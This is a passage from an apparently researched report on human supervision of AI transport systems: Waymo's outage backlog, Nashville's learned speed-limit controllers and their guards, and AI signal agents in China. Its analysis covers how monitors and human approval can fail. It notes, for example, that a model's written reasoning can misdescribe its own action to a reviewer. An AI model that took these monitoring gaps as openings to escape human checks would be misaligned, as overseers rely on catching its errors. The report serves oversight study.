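| About 5:55 | Waymo suspends its service and steps up efforts to park or recall its cars | Waymo |
| 6:00 to 8:00 | The city receives more reports of robotaxi problems than at any other time that day | SFMTA |

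Waymo resumed service the next day, except where the power was still off. *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a Waymo blog post from that week, says that congestion forced police to direct traffic by hand and that the company's cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals. It attributes the gridlock mainly to the scale of the outage, but acknowledges that a spike in requests created a backlog and that slow answers added to the congestion.

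The company counted 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the area. In over 96 per cent of them, the car eventually drove on by itself, and in the rest, people had to retrieve it. The stops involved 829 cars, which stopped about twice each on average. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, wrote after a city hearing in March 2026 that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, but that is the number of stops. Some of the cars were only stuck in ordinary congestion, so dividing the stops by the 7,000 crossings would not give a failure rate.

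### What the evidence establishes

City records confirm that Waymo's cars obstructed emergency services and public transport. SFMTA identified 42 separate incidents involving automated vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with 6 on the previous Saturday. In seven, a stopped Waymo car blocked a bus or another public transport vehicle, once for 41 minutes. The agency thinks its staff were too busy to report many other incidents. It also says it can't fully separate the effects of the robotaxis from those of the power cut in its records.

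The records also show a second queue, on Waymo's hotline for first responders. Between about 3 and 8 p.m., emergency dispatchers called it 31 times and spent over two and a half hours on these calls, most of it on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The city received about 40 per cent more emergency calls than usual that day, so it could hardly spare the dispatchers. Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually phoned Waymo's chief executive, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

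The explanation for the stops comes mainly from Waymo itself. Early on, outside experts suspected that the cars had lost their mobile connection. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith offered several explanations that he labelled as speculation. The connection might have failed, the cars might have rejected the assistants' advice, or the company might have handled the queue badly, with poor methods for sorting and assigning requests. Waymo's account of a backlog best fits poor queue handling. Its figure for cars that drove on by themselves also fits that explanation best, since a lasting loss of connection would probably have stranded more of them.

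Smith, a law professor who specialises in transport technology, also noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. Answering requests in the order they arrive can then waste time, because a car may get permission to go while another car is still in its way. According to SFCTA, Waymo told the hearing that it had since created a triage system. Waymo's representatives would not say how long its cars had blocked traffic, or how many remote staff it had for each car in operation.

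Fortune (2025) reported that Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety, called the episode an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. The two are not entirely separate, because the software made each car wait, which is a cautious choice for one car, and the company let hundreds of cars depend on that choice at the same time. Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation requests during its early deployment and was now adapting them to its current scale.

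### What Waymo and the regulators changed

Waymo's main software change gives its cars information about regional power cuts, so they can cross dark signals with fewer confirmations. Staff can now mark an area as blacked out, and an internal alert warns them if requests about dark signals suddenly increase. Both measures address weaknesses. In the invented example, the backlog reaches half its final size in seven minutes, whereas Waymo took almost an hour to suspend its service after requests surged.

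Fewer confirmations also give people fewer chances to catch a mistake. Outsiders can't judge how much this reduces safety. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that all seven companies the senator's staff questioned, including Waymo, refused to disclose how often remote assistants intervene.

In May 2026, staff at the California Public Utilities Commission asked Waymo how it protects riders during major disruptions. They approved its expansion plans that August in *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026). San Diego's transit agency had objected that stopped robotaxis could block its buses and trolleys, citing the December power cut in San Francisco. Staff replied that road safety was a matter for the state's Department of Motor Vehicles and that wider policy belonged in a separate rulemaking. They checked only whether Waymo's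 passenger safety plan met existing requirements, so the approval is not a finding about what went wrong during the power cut.

Other shared causes, crowds and flooding, have stopped Waymo's cars since then, and a fix for dark signals does little about either. On 4 July 2026, more than 100,000 people came to San Francisco for the fireworks, and Waymo's cars contributed to severe gridlock. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) quotes a letter in which the mayor cited reports that manual overrides for public safety staff had not worked as designed. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that in November several of the company's cars got stuck on flooded streets and caused traffic jams, and that the company paused its service again.

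Koopman and Missy Cummings, who co-wrote the drone study, want companies to meet additional permit requirements once their fleets pass a certain size, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*. San Francisco has similarly asked for emergency plans that scale with the fleet and joint exercises to test them.

### Road sections where many cars hand over together

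Cars that hand control to their own drivers can still disrupt each other, even though they don't have to wait for a shared pool of helpers. Suppose roadworks block both lanes and traffic has to pass in the bus lane. Automated cars that can't tell whether they may use the bus lane all return control to their drivers at about the same place. Correa, Maerivoet and colleagues call such a place a transition area in *Management of Transitions of Control in Mixed Traffic with Automated Vehicles*.

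A driver who brakes or changes lane unexpectedly while taking over forces the cars behind to react. If those cars are also handing over control, or are close to the limits of their automation, the disturbance can trigger further handovers. A driver who doesn't respond causes a bigger disturbance, because the car then stops, usually in its own lane.

Correa and colleagues worked on TransAID, a European research project that developed three ways for traffic managers to deal with transition areas:

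- Prevent the handovers. Roadside equipment sends the cars a path through the bus lane, or advises them on speed and lane choice, so that they can keep driving themselves.
- Spread the handovers out. If traffic managers can predict the problem but not prevent it, they give the cars different times and places to hand over, well before the roadworks.
- Manage the handovers that remain. If a driver doesn't respond, the system guides the car to a safe stopping place where it will disturb traffic less.

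Traffic managers have to start spreading handovers out a long way upstream. The simulator research described earlier found that drivers can need 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily after taking over, and a car at 100 km/h covers about a kilometre in that time. Even the last car to hand over should therefore do so about a kilometre before the roadworks, and the others earlier. As a result, many drivers lose the use of automation sooner than their own cars would require. The method also depends on cars that can receive the instructions. Roadside signs can give drivers of older cars general advice, but they can't give each car its own place to hand over.

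The benefits may depend on how much warning the traffic managers have. McMorrow (2021), in *Management of Transitions of Control in Cooperative Autonomous Vehicles in Mixed Traffic*, simulated a four-way junction with one exit lane closed. When the closure was planned, traffic management reduced near-collisions by 11 per cent and average trip time by 17 per cent. When an unexpected incident closed the lane, it cut trip time by 10 per cent but increased near-collisions by 14 per cent. The simulation shows that a measure can speed up traffic while making it less safe, but the percentages may not apply elsewhere because they come from a master's dissertation that simulated one type of junction.

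### A centre with hundreds of AI-run junctions

A traffic management centre that supervises hundreds of AI traffic controllers could face both problems. Its junctions share a few operators, as the robotaxis shared remote assistants. Each junction also affects its neighbours, as cars do in a transition area. A power cut, a network failure or a bad update can hit many junctions at once. Copies of the same learned controller may also reach their limits at the same time, for example when an evacuation creates traffic unlike anything in their training.

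Suppose 300 junctions request a takeover at the same time, and each of three operators needs two minutes per junction. They would finish the last junction after 200 minutes. If software grouped the requests into 15 areas, and an operator could set a plan for a whole area in five minutes, the work would take 25 minutes. This saves time only if one plan suits every junction in an area, and operators would need to check the junctions where it might not.

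Leaving a junction waiting can also do more harm than leaving a car waiting. There can't be more requests than junctions, but vehicles keep arriving, and a queue that reaches the next junction can cause a new problem there. Operators should therefore not always take requests in order of arrival. A junction on an ambulance route, or one whose queue is blocking three others, should come first even if its request came last.

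Limiting how many requests can arrive together makes more sense than hiring enough operators for the worst hour. Hiring that many is expensive, and most of them would have little to do on ordinary days, when long quiet shifts wear down attention. A centre can install software updates in a few junctions at a time, and after a football match it can return junctions to AI control in small groups. For the surges it can't prevent, it needs an alarm that counts requests across the whole network, because an operator busy with one junction may not notice that a hundred others have the same fault. It also needs a separate line for police and ambulance dispatchers, answered by someone not already dealing with the backlog.

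## AI controllers now running on roads, and who watches them

Some road authorities already use AI traffic controllers on a large scale. Near Nashville, learned controllers began setting the speed limits on a 17-mile stretch of motorway in March 2024. Shanghai's police were using AI software at more than 1,800 junctions by December 2026. People supervise these systems in very different ways, and published accounts of the Chinese city systems rarely identify who approves a change.

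| Where | What the AI decides | How often | Known limits | What people do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interstate 24 near Nashville | Speed limits on 67 gantries | Every 30 seconds | 30 to 70 mph, an action mask and three safety guards | Watch the road and can cap the limits |
| Shanghai, 1,800+ junctions | Signal timings; also suggests new lane layouts | In real time, according to police | Not reported | Draw up larger schemes; role in routine changes not reported |
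| Chaoyang district, Beijing, 62 junctions | Signal timings | Inspection round every 15 to 20 minutes | Not reported | Not reported |
| Haidian district, Beijing, 19 junctions | Length of greens | About 200 candidate plans in 50 seconds | Adds 1 to 15 seconds | Not reported |
| Unnamed Chinese city, 10 junctions | Signal plans; live changes during incidents | Plans for the next day | Compulsory pedestrian phase at peak times | Approve plans and supervise live changes |
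| North Carolina, 2,500 signals | Nothing in real time | Not applicable | Not applicable | Change the timings themselves |

### How the Nashville controllers choose a speed limit

Interstate 24 has 34 gantries westbound and 33 eastbound, about half a mile apart. Each gantry has its own controller, but all 67 controllers use the same learned decision rule. Zhang and colleagues, who built the system, give each controller the speed and occupancy (how much of the time vehicles fill the detection zone) measured by radar at its own gantry and at the next one upstream. Each controller also receives the speed limit just set at the next gantry downstream. The controllers therefore set their limits in order, starting with the one furthest along the road, so that each can prepare drivers for the next sign they will see. None of them has any information about traffic several miles away.

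The team trained the rule by reinforcement learning in a simulation of seven miles of the same road, with eight controllers. A busy slip road caused a jam in the first hour, which cleared in the second hour after the main flow halved. The reward penalised high speed limits in congested traffic, favoured a smooth series of lower limits ahead of a queue, and favoured high limits when the road was clear. The team assumed that only 5 per cent of drivers would obey the signs, although a driver who slows down also holds back the cars behind.

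After training, the team tested the rule on a simulated 17-mile road with 34 controllers, several bottlenecks and different levels of driver obedience. It then fed live radar data from the real road into the software without showing the results to drivers. In this "open-loop" stage, the team could catch strange speed limits before drivers saw them, but it could not observe how traffic responded until the launch on 8 March 2024.

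Each new version runs on live data at Vanderbilt University for about a month, then has to pass a checklist while connected to the control room's own software. The team had released 16 versions this way by December 2024. It also keeps a copy of the live system running at the university to spot disruptions quickly.

### The action mask and the safety guards

Four fixed rules restrict what the learned controllers can display. The action mask removes options before a controller chooses, and the three safety guards check its choice afterwards.

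| Rule | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Action mask | Rules out any limit more than 10 mph above the next gantry's | The next gantry shows 30, so this one can show 40 at most |
| Speed matching | Replaces a choice of 30, or of 70 in dense traffic, with the measured speed rounded up to a multiple of 10 | The controller picks 70 in dense traffic moving at 42 mph, and the sign shows 50 |
| Maximum limit | Lowers any limit that exceeds the legal maximum or one set by an operator | The controller picks 70 where the maximum is 55, and the sign shows 55 |
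| Debounce | Lowers a single sign that is higher than both its neighbours | 30, 60, 50 becomes 30, 50, 50 |

The mask enforces a US road sign standard that allows steps of at most 10 mph when a group of signs is slowing traffic. Speed matching exists because the traffic management centre wanted limits it could easily explain to drivers, even if this ruled out some cleverer ways of smoothing traffic waves. When the controller picks 30 mph, this guard also keeps the result within 10 mph of the next gantry's limit.

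The published descriptions of the debounce rule differ. The current one lowers the odd sign to the higher of its two neighbours, as in the table. *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives a formula that uses the lower neighbour, which would produce 30, 30, 50. The team may have changed the rule, or one of the formulas may contain a mistake. Both versions remove the bounce, but the older one would keep drivers at 30 for an extra half mile.

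The guards leave gaps. Speed matching never changes a choice of 40, 50 or 60 mph, because the team expected large mismatches mainly at the two extremes. If traffic is moving at 20 mph and the controller picks 60, the sign shows 60 unless the next gantry shows 40 or less, in which case the mask blocks that choice.

The mask makes it less likely that a sign will show 70 half a mile before a queue, the error described earlier. It allows 70 only if the controller at the next gantry has chosen at least 60, so two controllers would probably have to misjudge the same stretch of road. That could still happen, because they use the same decision rule and share some radar data. The software also interpolates missing radar readings, so a controller may be working from an estimate.

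### What the 98 per cent figure covers

Zhang and colleagues report that the learned rule runs without any guard stepping in up to 98 per cent of the time. They analysed 34,032,683 decisions from the first six months, when drivers made about 28 million trips on the road. The table shows the share of decisions that no guard changed.

| Gantries and time of day | Westbound | Eastbound |
|---|---|---|
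| All gantries, all day | 81.3% | 87.4% |
| All gantries, peak hours | 78.4% | 84.4% |
| Only gantries with a 70 mph maximum, all day | 98.4% | 97.6% |
| Only gantries with a 70 mph maximum, peak hours | 93.0% | 86.5% |

The headline figure leaves out six gantries in each direction that have lower maximum limits. All the controllers share one learned rule that doesn't account for these local limits, so the maximum-limit guard corrects these signs whenever the road is clear. Leaving them out is reasonable for judging the learned rule, because the corrections are routine. But the figures for all gantries better show how often the learned choice reaches drivers unchanged.

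The all-day average also obscures the busiest periods because it includes the night, when the right limit is nearly always 70 and easy to choose. In the eastbound peak, the guards change 13.5 per cent of the limits even on the 27 gantries with a 70 mph maximum. They correct about seven of the 54 decisions made on those gantries each minute, mostly through speed matching. No operator could make that many corrections by hand while also watching the road.

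The count starts after the action mask has removed forbidden limits, so it doesn't include the times when the controller would otherwise have chosen one. More importantly, it doesn't measure whether a limit was right. A sign that shows 60 above crawling traffic can count towards the 98 per cent, because no guard checks the limit against the traffic's speed.

### How often drivers got the right warning

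To find out how well the signs warned drivers, the team used I-24 MOTION, a set of 276 cameras that track vehicles along about four miles of the road. The team reconstructed the speeds that drivers would have met in each lane on 15 weekday mornings in June 2024. If a driver had to slow below 30 mph between two gantries, the team checked whether the first gantry had shown 30, the lowest limit available.

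It had done so 88.6 per cent of the time. The older rule-based software, running on the same data without controlling the signs, did so 74.4 per cent of the time. False warnings were rare with both, at 1.6 and 1.7 per cent. The learned controllers missed about one case in nine by this strict standard, although some of those drivers would have seen a reduction to 40 or 50.

When the team judged the same controllers by the roadside radars instead of the cameras, the success rate appeared to be 98.0 per cent. The system averages the radar speeds over 90 seconds, which can hide short waves of slow traffic. An operator whose screen relies on the same radars would therefore see better performance than drivers experience. The controllers would also have done better with camera data as input, giving the right warning 94.0 per cent of the time.

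### Crashes before and after

The speed limit system first went live in June 2023 with rule-based software. Zhang and colleagues compared the following year with the year before. They counted the limits as active wherever the nearest sign showed a limit below its maximum or, for the year before launch, would have shown one if the system had existed.

| Crashes per month | Year before | Year after | Change |
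|---|---|---|---|
| Limits active | 18.4 | 15.8 | −14% |
| Limits inactive | 23.6 | 26.5 | +12% |
| Secondary crashes | 7.2 | 3.6 | −50% |

A secondary crash results from an earlier one, for example when a driver runs into the queue behind it. According to the paper's abstract, the system reduced the crash rate by 26 per cent. That figure doesn't appear in the detailed results, but it equals the 14 per cent fall plus the 12 per cent rise. The two rows add up to 42.0 crashes a month before and 42.3 after, so the total hardly changed, while traffic grew by 6.6 per cent.

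The system may have reduced crashes if they would otherwise have risen everywhere, as the team says they did on similar roads nearby. If crashes with active limits had risen by 12 per cent, as they did when the limits were inactive, there would have been about 20.7 a month. The actual figure of 15.8 would then be a 24 per cent reduction. But the inactive periods are a weak comparison group, because quiet and congested traffic can change for different reasons.

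Chance is another possible explanation. Over a year, crashes with active limits fell from about 221 to 190. If crashes happen independently, the standard deviation of the difference between two such counts is roughly

√(221 + 190) ≈ 20

so a fall of 31 is about one and a half standard deviations, which could plausibly be luck. Secondary crashes fell by 43, from about 86 to 43, and the standard deviation there is only about 11. Luck is an unlikely explanation for that fall, but faster clearance of crashes or a change in how staff recorded them could have contributed.

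The results also provide little evidence about AI in particular, because rule-based software ran the signs for more than eight months of the "after" year, until the learned controllers took over in March 2024. Zhang and colleagues call the results preliminary and expect them to change.

### What the Nashville operators do

Operators don't approve the speed limits, but they can set a maximum. This can only lower a limit, so they can use it to correct a sign that shows 70 above a queue, but not one that shows 30 on an empty road.

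The team also compared how quickly the controllers and the control room responded to unexpected congestion, such as a jam after a crash. It found 546 such events between January and June 2024, including some from the open-loop period. The learned controllers lowered a speed limit less than a minute after the congestion began, on average, compared with 2.15 minutes for the older software. When the control room recorded an event, it did so on average more than nine minutes after the congestion began, with a standard deviation of ten minutes.

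A late record doesn't prove that operators noticed late. Someone who sees a crash on camera may call the police and a tow truck before filling in the record. The researchers also marked the start of each event by hand on maps of radar data, the kind of data the controllers use, so an operator who saw an event before it appeared in the radar data would get no credit for seeing it earlier. But only 337 of the 546 events had a record. Operators may have considered the other 209 too minor to record, or they may never have noticed them.

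Even if operators notice most events several minutes before they record them, they are unlikely to catch a wrong limit that lasts only a minute or two. During errors that short, the system in effect runs unsupervised, with safety guards.

Some control-room staff have started using the controllers as an alarm. When speed limits drop at an unusual time or place, they point a nearby camera at the road to check for a crash. This is sensible because the system reacts within a minute, and it probably gets help to some crashes sooner. But it directs staff to places where the controllers have already found a problem. If the radars miss a queue, the limits stay high and staff have no reason to check the camera. In the flight simulation described earlier, people who had a computer monitoring for them missed events for the same reason.

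### Shanghai's police system

Shanghai's traffic police developed their own system and built it into their existing road management platform, according to the Shanghai government's *AI-powered traffic management eases congestion in Shanghai* (2025). Almost everything published about the system's performance comes from the police, either directly or through the press.

Yang (2026), who covered a police briefing for a Shanghai evening paper, reports that the police trained a large AI model on more than 950,000 items of knowledge about roads, signals, markings and ways to relieve congestion, and that experienced officers helped correct it over 48 rounds. At first, the model mistook brief stops, such as cars giving way to pedestrians, for congestion. The police then compiled more than 6,000 typical cases of vehicles lingering at a junction. The accuracy of its congestion alarms rose from 84.4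 to 96.7 per cent after five rounds of training on these cases.

Even at that accuracy, if each of 1,800 junctions raised one alarm an hour, about 59 alarms an hour would be wrong. The accuracy figure covers only alarms that the model raised, so it doesn't show how many jams the model missed.

Yang reports that congestion alarms now take 5 to 10 seconds instead of 5 to 10 minutes, and that signal plans take effect in real time instead of after one or two weeks. Officers might still approve each plan with a click, but Yang mentions no such step. In July 2026, a senior officer quoted in Xinhua's *疏通城市“经络”，“AI”这样缓解超大城市拥堵* (2026) described the earlier model's output as fully automatic signal adjustments. A newer version, which the police call an agent, can also suggest new lane layouts and ways to regroup the signals in an area.

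In the same article, a veteran officer said that more than half of the team used to spend the morning peak watching trouble spots and adjusting signals by hand. Officers now have more time for enforcement. The change also means fewer people watch the junctions, and they get less practice at the manual control they would need if the software failed.

The best evidence of people making the decisions comes from Wujiaochang, a shopping district beside two universities. Zhou (2026), in *上海公安通过科技赋能精细分配通行资源*, reports that the agent traced the area's congestion mainly to a narrow cycle lane and poorly coordinated signals. It recommended widening the lane and holding back right-turning cars when many cyclists are queuing. The traffic police then drew up a signal plan in which one junction starts clearing its queue 12 seconds before the previous junction releases its traffic, to make room. Alarms about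 conflicts between cars and cyclists in the evening peak fell from over 300 a day to just over 20.

People therefore seem to decide on larger schemes, at least in this case. Zhou doesn't say whether anyone approves the smaller changes that follow, such as each red light shown to cars turning right when the queue of cyclists is long.

The reported benefits have varied as the system has grown. The Shanghai government's *AI takes the wheel in Shanghai's traffic battle* (2026) also gives the January figures.

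| Date | Junctions | Speed gain at junctions | On main roads | Across areas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 360 | 12.9% | Not given | Not given |
| July 2026 | 1,200+ | 4.1% | 14.3% | 12% |
| December 2026 | 1,800+ | 11.9% | 13.4% | 10.6% |

These numbers are hard to reconcile. If the first 1,200 junctions had stayed at 4.1 per cent, the 600 new ones would have needed an average gain of 27.5 per cent to bring the total to 11.9. The software may have improved a lot between July and December, or the police may have changed the baseline or the method of calculation. The January figure is also slightly off, since the average speeds Yang gives, 21.87 km/h before and 24.53 km/h after, amount to a gain of 12.2 per cent. The speeds came from an outside company's navigation data, so they are more credible than police measurements would be, but none of the reports mentions a comparison with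 similar junctions that had no AI.

### Beijing's signal agents

Beijing has several separate systems. The one with the most published detail covers 62 junctions in Chaoyang district, mainly along Chaoyang Road and in the Wangjing area. It started in June 2026. Beijing Daily's *“AI交警”上岗北京朝阳62个路口，朝阳路等灯次数少了一半* (2026) bases its description on an interview with Qianfang Technology, which installed the system.

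The software has five agents, for coordination, diagnosis, optimisation, control and evaluation. The diagnosis agent scans the network around the clock for more than 30 kinds of event, using navigation data, roadside video and road network data. The optimisation agent writes a new timing plan, and the control agent sends it to the signals. A full inspection round takes 15 to 20 minutes and replaces a manual check in which staff went through reports junction by junction.

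Drivers making a round trip along Chaoyang Road outside peak hours pass 58 sets of signals and now stop seven or eight times, down from 18 or 19. Average delay at the main junctions fell by more than 15 per cent. The newspaper says these figures come from monitoring but doesn't say who did the monitoring.

The article says that the city's traffic authorities guided the installation, but not whether an officer sees a plan before the control agent sends it out. Qianfang describes the process as a closed loop, which suggests that no approval is needed and means that one part of the company's software evaluates the work of another. The Nashville results show the risk. The controllers there looked almost ten percentage points better when the team judged them by the same radar data that the controllers used. If Qianfang's evaluation agent relies on the same video and navigation data as the agent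 that writes the plans, it could miss the same errors.

A day later, a commentary in The Beijing News, *“AI交警”上岗，提升通行效率也是治堵良策* (2026), welcomed the system but pointed out that it depends heavily on sensors and network connections. It called for a sound plan for people to take over if equipment fails, the network goes down or extreme weather hits, so that signals could return quickly to conventional control. It doesn't show that Chaoyang lacks such a plan.

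In Haidian district, a different system runs 19 junctions. Its software can produce about 200 timing plans in 50 seconds and adds between 1 and 15 seconds to a green when a junction is congested, according to Beijing Daily's *北京19个路口上线AI红绿灯，拥堵指数下降约19%* (2026). A 15-second cap would limit the harm from any single mistake, much as the maximum green does at an ordinary signal, though the article presents it as a feature, not a safety rule. Average speed rose by about 21 per cent at 13 of the junctions. A district official told the newspaper that AI controls the lights, and the article mentions no one who approves the changes. A person could not review 200 plans in 50 seconds, so they could at most approve the one the software selects.

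A third system, in Tongzhou district, changes its method with the time of day. *Beijing's autonomous intelligent signal light, China (People's Republic of)*, a case study from U4SSC, a United Nations initiative on smart cities, describes how each junction adapts separately when traffic is light. At peak times, the system coordinates a whole region and diverts traffic around its edge. This matters for supervision because an error in a regional plan can affect many junctions at once, when the roads are fullest.

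### What a guide from Jiangsu asks for

A standard from Jiangsu, the province next to Shanghai, gives some idea of what Chinese specialists expect of such systems. The Jiangsu Internet Association's *高快速路交通管控智能体系统应用指南* (2026) is an industry guide drafted by universities, companies and a few public bodies. It covers AI agents that manage motorways and urban expressways, but not ordinary city junctions in Shanghai or Beijing.

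The guide requires that traffic managers be able to change signal timings by hand from a console, and that the system respond within 5 seconds. This rule doesn't limit how long a person may take to notice a problem or require anyone to approve a plan in advance. Automatic changes have to take effect within 10 seconds of a change in traffic, which would leave little time for approval.

Other requirements would make supervision easier. The system must keep operation logs for at least a year, notify responsible staff within a minute of an incident warning, and offer preset plans for emergencies. Operating organisations should hold emergency drills at least twice a year. But the guide accepts 80 per cent accuracy in detecting major incidents at night or in bad weather, so staff who rely on the system's alarms could miss some of those where they are most needed.

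### Traffic-R1, a language model with human approval

Experts in one large, unnamed Chinese city must approve an AI controller's routine plans before they take effect. *Traffic-R1* (Zou, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes the controller, a fairly small language model that helps run ten junctions in a commercial district used by over 55,000 drivers a day. Three of the seven developers work for PCITECH, a technology company, so this is partly a vendor's account.

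The model reads a text description of the queues at a junction, writes its reasoning and chooses which movements get the next green. In the first of two training stages, the team built a set of 3,000 traffic situations with help from 11 traffic control experts. A base model proposed an action for each situation, a simulator tested it, and two experts accepted or corrected it. The team then rewarded the model when its choice matched the approved action and its answer had the right format. The data contained no explanations because the team wanted the model to develop its own reasoning rather than copy someone else's.

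In the second stage, the model practised on a simulated grid of 16 junctions with up to 8,000 vehicles an hour. Its reward depended on queues and waiting times over the whole run. Because it is hard to tell which green caused which queue, the team divided the total equally:

reward per decision = total reward / number of decisions

A good decision in a bad run gets the same low reward as the bad decisions around it, but over many runs, good decisions should tend to get higher rewards on average.

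To test the model on unusual events, the team wrote 200 short descriptions based on traffic departments' incident records, including crashes, stopped school buses and pedestrians on the road. The model had to choose one of four signal phases, and an answer counted as correct if it matched what the traffic managers had done. The model scored 0.85, or about 30 mismatches in 200, compared with 0.25 for random guessing. Two much larger general models, DeepSeek-R1 and a version of Qwen2.5, scored 0.93 and 0.88.

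The managers' own responses were judgement calls, so a mismatch isn't necessarily dangerous. Their recorded answer to a crash in an eastbound lane was to give the east–west road a green, but when vehicles spun out in a westbound lane, it was to give the north–south road the green. The score measures agreement with experienced people and doesn't distinguish harmless differences from choices that would send cars into a crash scene.

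The written reasoning should help a person check the model, but it can also mislead. In one published example, the model selects the north–south phase so that schoolchildren can cross, and its explanation describes that phase as a pedestrian crossing. In the model's instructions, however, the phase gives a green light to cars going straight ahead. Someone who read only the explanation might believe the cars had a red light.

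Zou and colleagues write that regulatory and safety requirements make fully automatic live control infeasible on public roads. For ordinary traffic, separate software therefore forecasts the next day's flows from the past 30 days of data, and the Traffic-R1 model turns the forecast into a signal plan. Experts at the traffic authority review the plan and give final approval before it takes effect. The model makes immediate changes only during incidents, under expert supervision.

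This is hard to reconcile with the newspaper reports from Beijing and Shanghai, in which software appears to send out its own plans every day. Cities may interpret the requirements differently, or Beijing and Shanghai may have an approval step that the reports left out.

### Six weeks of Traffic-R1 on the street

The team compared Traffic-R1 with manual control by the city's operators over six weeks, alternating between the two each week. It measured queues on weekday evenings from 4 p.m. to 7.30 p.m. With Traffic-R1, the average queue was 9.3 per cent shorter and the longest queue 4.4 per cent shorter. Staff time fell by roughly 75 per cent, from over 2 hours a day to over half an hour.

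Alternating weeks is a better design than a before-and-after comparison, because a gradual change in traffic affects both methods. But each method had only about 15 evenings, and Zou and colleagues don't report how much queues varied from evening to evening. A few wet days or one bad crash could account for part of the difference. The claims in the abstract are smaller (queues more than 5 per cent shorter and half the workload), and Zou, Yang and colleagues (2026) repeated them in the conference version.

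At half an hour a day for ten junctions, the experts have at most three minutes per junction to check plans before approving them. That may be enough to spot a missing pedestrian phase or an absurdly long green, but it is probably too short to work out how a plan will affect queues at the neighbouring junctions. Experts who see one good plan after another also have less reason to look closely, as in the research on complacency. The paper doesn't give the number of plans they rejected or corrected, which would help to show whether the approval is a real check.

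Language models sometimes produce confident statements with no basis in their input, and the developers could not study how often this would destabilise signals across a large network. They also could not collect drivers' reactions. They attribute these gaps to the small scale of the deployment, limited access, privacy and safety rules, and the cost of long trials. The errors that matter most for safety may be too rare to show up at ten junctions in six weeks.

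### Signals that engineers still retime themselves

Some American systems do not use AI for live control. North Carolina's transport department uses software from Flow Labs at 2,500 signals. The software applies machine learning to data from connected vehicles and monitors how well each junction works. According to Smart Cities Dive's *North Carolina installs 2,500 AI-based traffic signals*, it gives engineers the information to improve signal timings without first sending people to study the junction, but does not manage traffic in real time. That description comes from the company's press release.

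Washington, DC, has taken a similar approach at more than 1,600 junctions, after a year-long pilot at just over 50. Its platform measures signal performance to help city staff make better-informed decisions about timing, according to APTA Passenger Transport's *DDOT Uses Data Analytics to Advance Smart Signal Operations Across Washington, DC* (2026).

In both places, a mistake by the software reaches the road only if an engineer acts on it. The engineer has time to look at the junction, ask a colleague or wait for another week of data, which an operator near Nashville can't do with a speed limit that changes every 30 seconds. But changes take longer to reach the road. Shanghai's police used to need a week or two to put a new signal plan into effect, which is soon enough to fix a green that is too short every morning but too late to help with a crash that happened five minutes ago.

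## From a fault to recovery on a road network

Suppose an AI traffic controller runs the signals where a main road enters a city. At 5 p.m. some of the main road's detectors fail and report empty lanes, so the controller cuts the main road's green light from 45 seconds to 30, and a queue starts to grow. The table traces this hypothetical fault through to recovery.

| Time | Stage | What happens |
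|---|---|---|
| 5:00 | Fault | The detectors fail and the controller shortens the green |
| 5:09 | Notice | An operator sees a long queue on a camera |
| 5:12 | Diagnosis | The operator compares the camera view with the detector readings and finds the dead detectors |
| 5:14 | Control | The operator switches the junction to a fixed plan with a 45-second green |
| 5:28 | Recovery | The queue clears |
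| Next day | Repair | A contractor replaces the detectors, and the junction returns to AI control |

Nine minutes is a plausible time for the second stage, since the Nashville control room took slightly longer, on average, to record unexpected congestion. This stage can take even longer on city streets. *MalLight* (2024), a paper on malfunctioning signals, notes that detection typically relies on reports from road users, which often come late. FHWA also lists alert motorists and staff among those whose observations lead engineers to retime a signal. A motorist can easily report a dark signal, but few would report a green that is 15 seconds too short.

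### How learned controllers fail

Chen, Fang and Sadeh wrote in *The Real Deal* (2022) that they knew of no signal controller trained by reinforcement learning that had run on a real street. The obstacles they listed included unreliable detectors and communications, decisions that nobody could interpret, and road users other than cars. Researchers have since tested many such problems in simulation, where they can introduce one fault at a time.

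Al Rafi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest test in *Sim2Signal*. They trained controllers in one simulation and ran them in a second, altered one that stood in for the street. They used ten road networks modelled on five places in the United States, Germany and China, and also tried 18 methods of making controllers cope with the differences between the two simulations.

| What differed from training | Examples | Did the remedies work? |
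|---|---|---|
| What the controller observes | Noisy or dead detectors; detectors that cover only the last 10 to 100 metres | Unreliably |
| How the signals carry out its choices | Delays of 20 to 60 seconds; restrictions on the order of phases | Yes, in most cases |
| How vehicles move | Heavier loads, rain, snow | Unreliably |
| What the road authority wants | More weight on emissions, safety or fairness | Unreliably |

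All four kinds of difference made control worse, and delayed signal changes had the largest effect. These controllers made a choice every 10 seconds, so a signal that changed a minute late was based on traffic from six choices earlier. Practice with the delay helped only a little. Controllers did much better when they predicted what the traffic would be like by the time the signal changed.

The second environment was still a simulation. It had no pedestrians and introduced only one kind of difference at a time, but a real controller would face at least two on a wet evening with a failed detector.

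**Broken detectors.** Dead detectors did less harm than the other observation problems in that test, but the remedies often made things worse. An older study, *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control* (Rodrigues and Azevedo, 2019), shows how much the controller's design matters. It simulated one junction where all the detectors for a phase could fail together and report no queue. Each group was out of service about 16 per cent of the time.

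| Control | Detectors | Average travel time |
|---|---|---|
| Learned | Working | 202 s |
| Actuated | Working | 300 s |
| Fixed-time | None needed | 341 s |
| Learned, with dropout | Failing, short or long faults | 286 or 281 s |
| Learned, without dropout | Failing, short or long faults | 355 or 437 s |

Dropout switches off random parts of a neural network during training, so that the network doesn't rely too heavily on any one input. When detectors failed, the learned controller trained with dropout still beat actuated control with perfect detectors. The version trained without dropout did worse than a fixed plan that used no detectors, even though it had experienced failures in training. The two designs performed about equally well when all detectors worked, so a buyer who saw only those results could not tell them apart.

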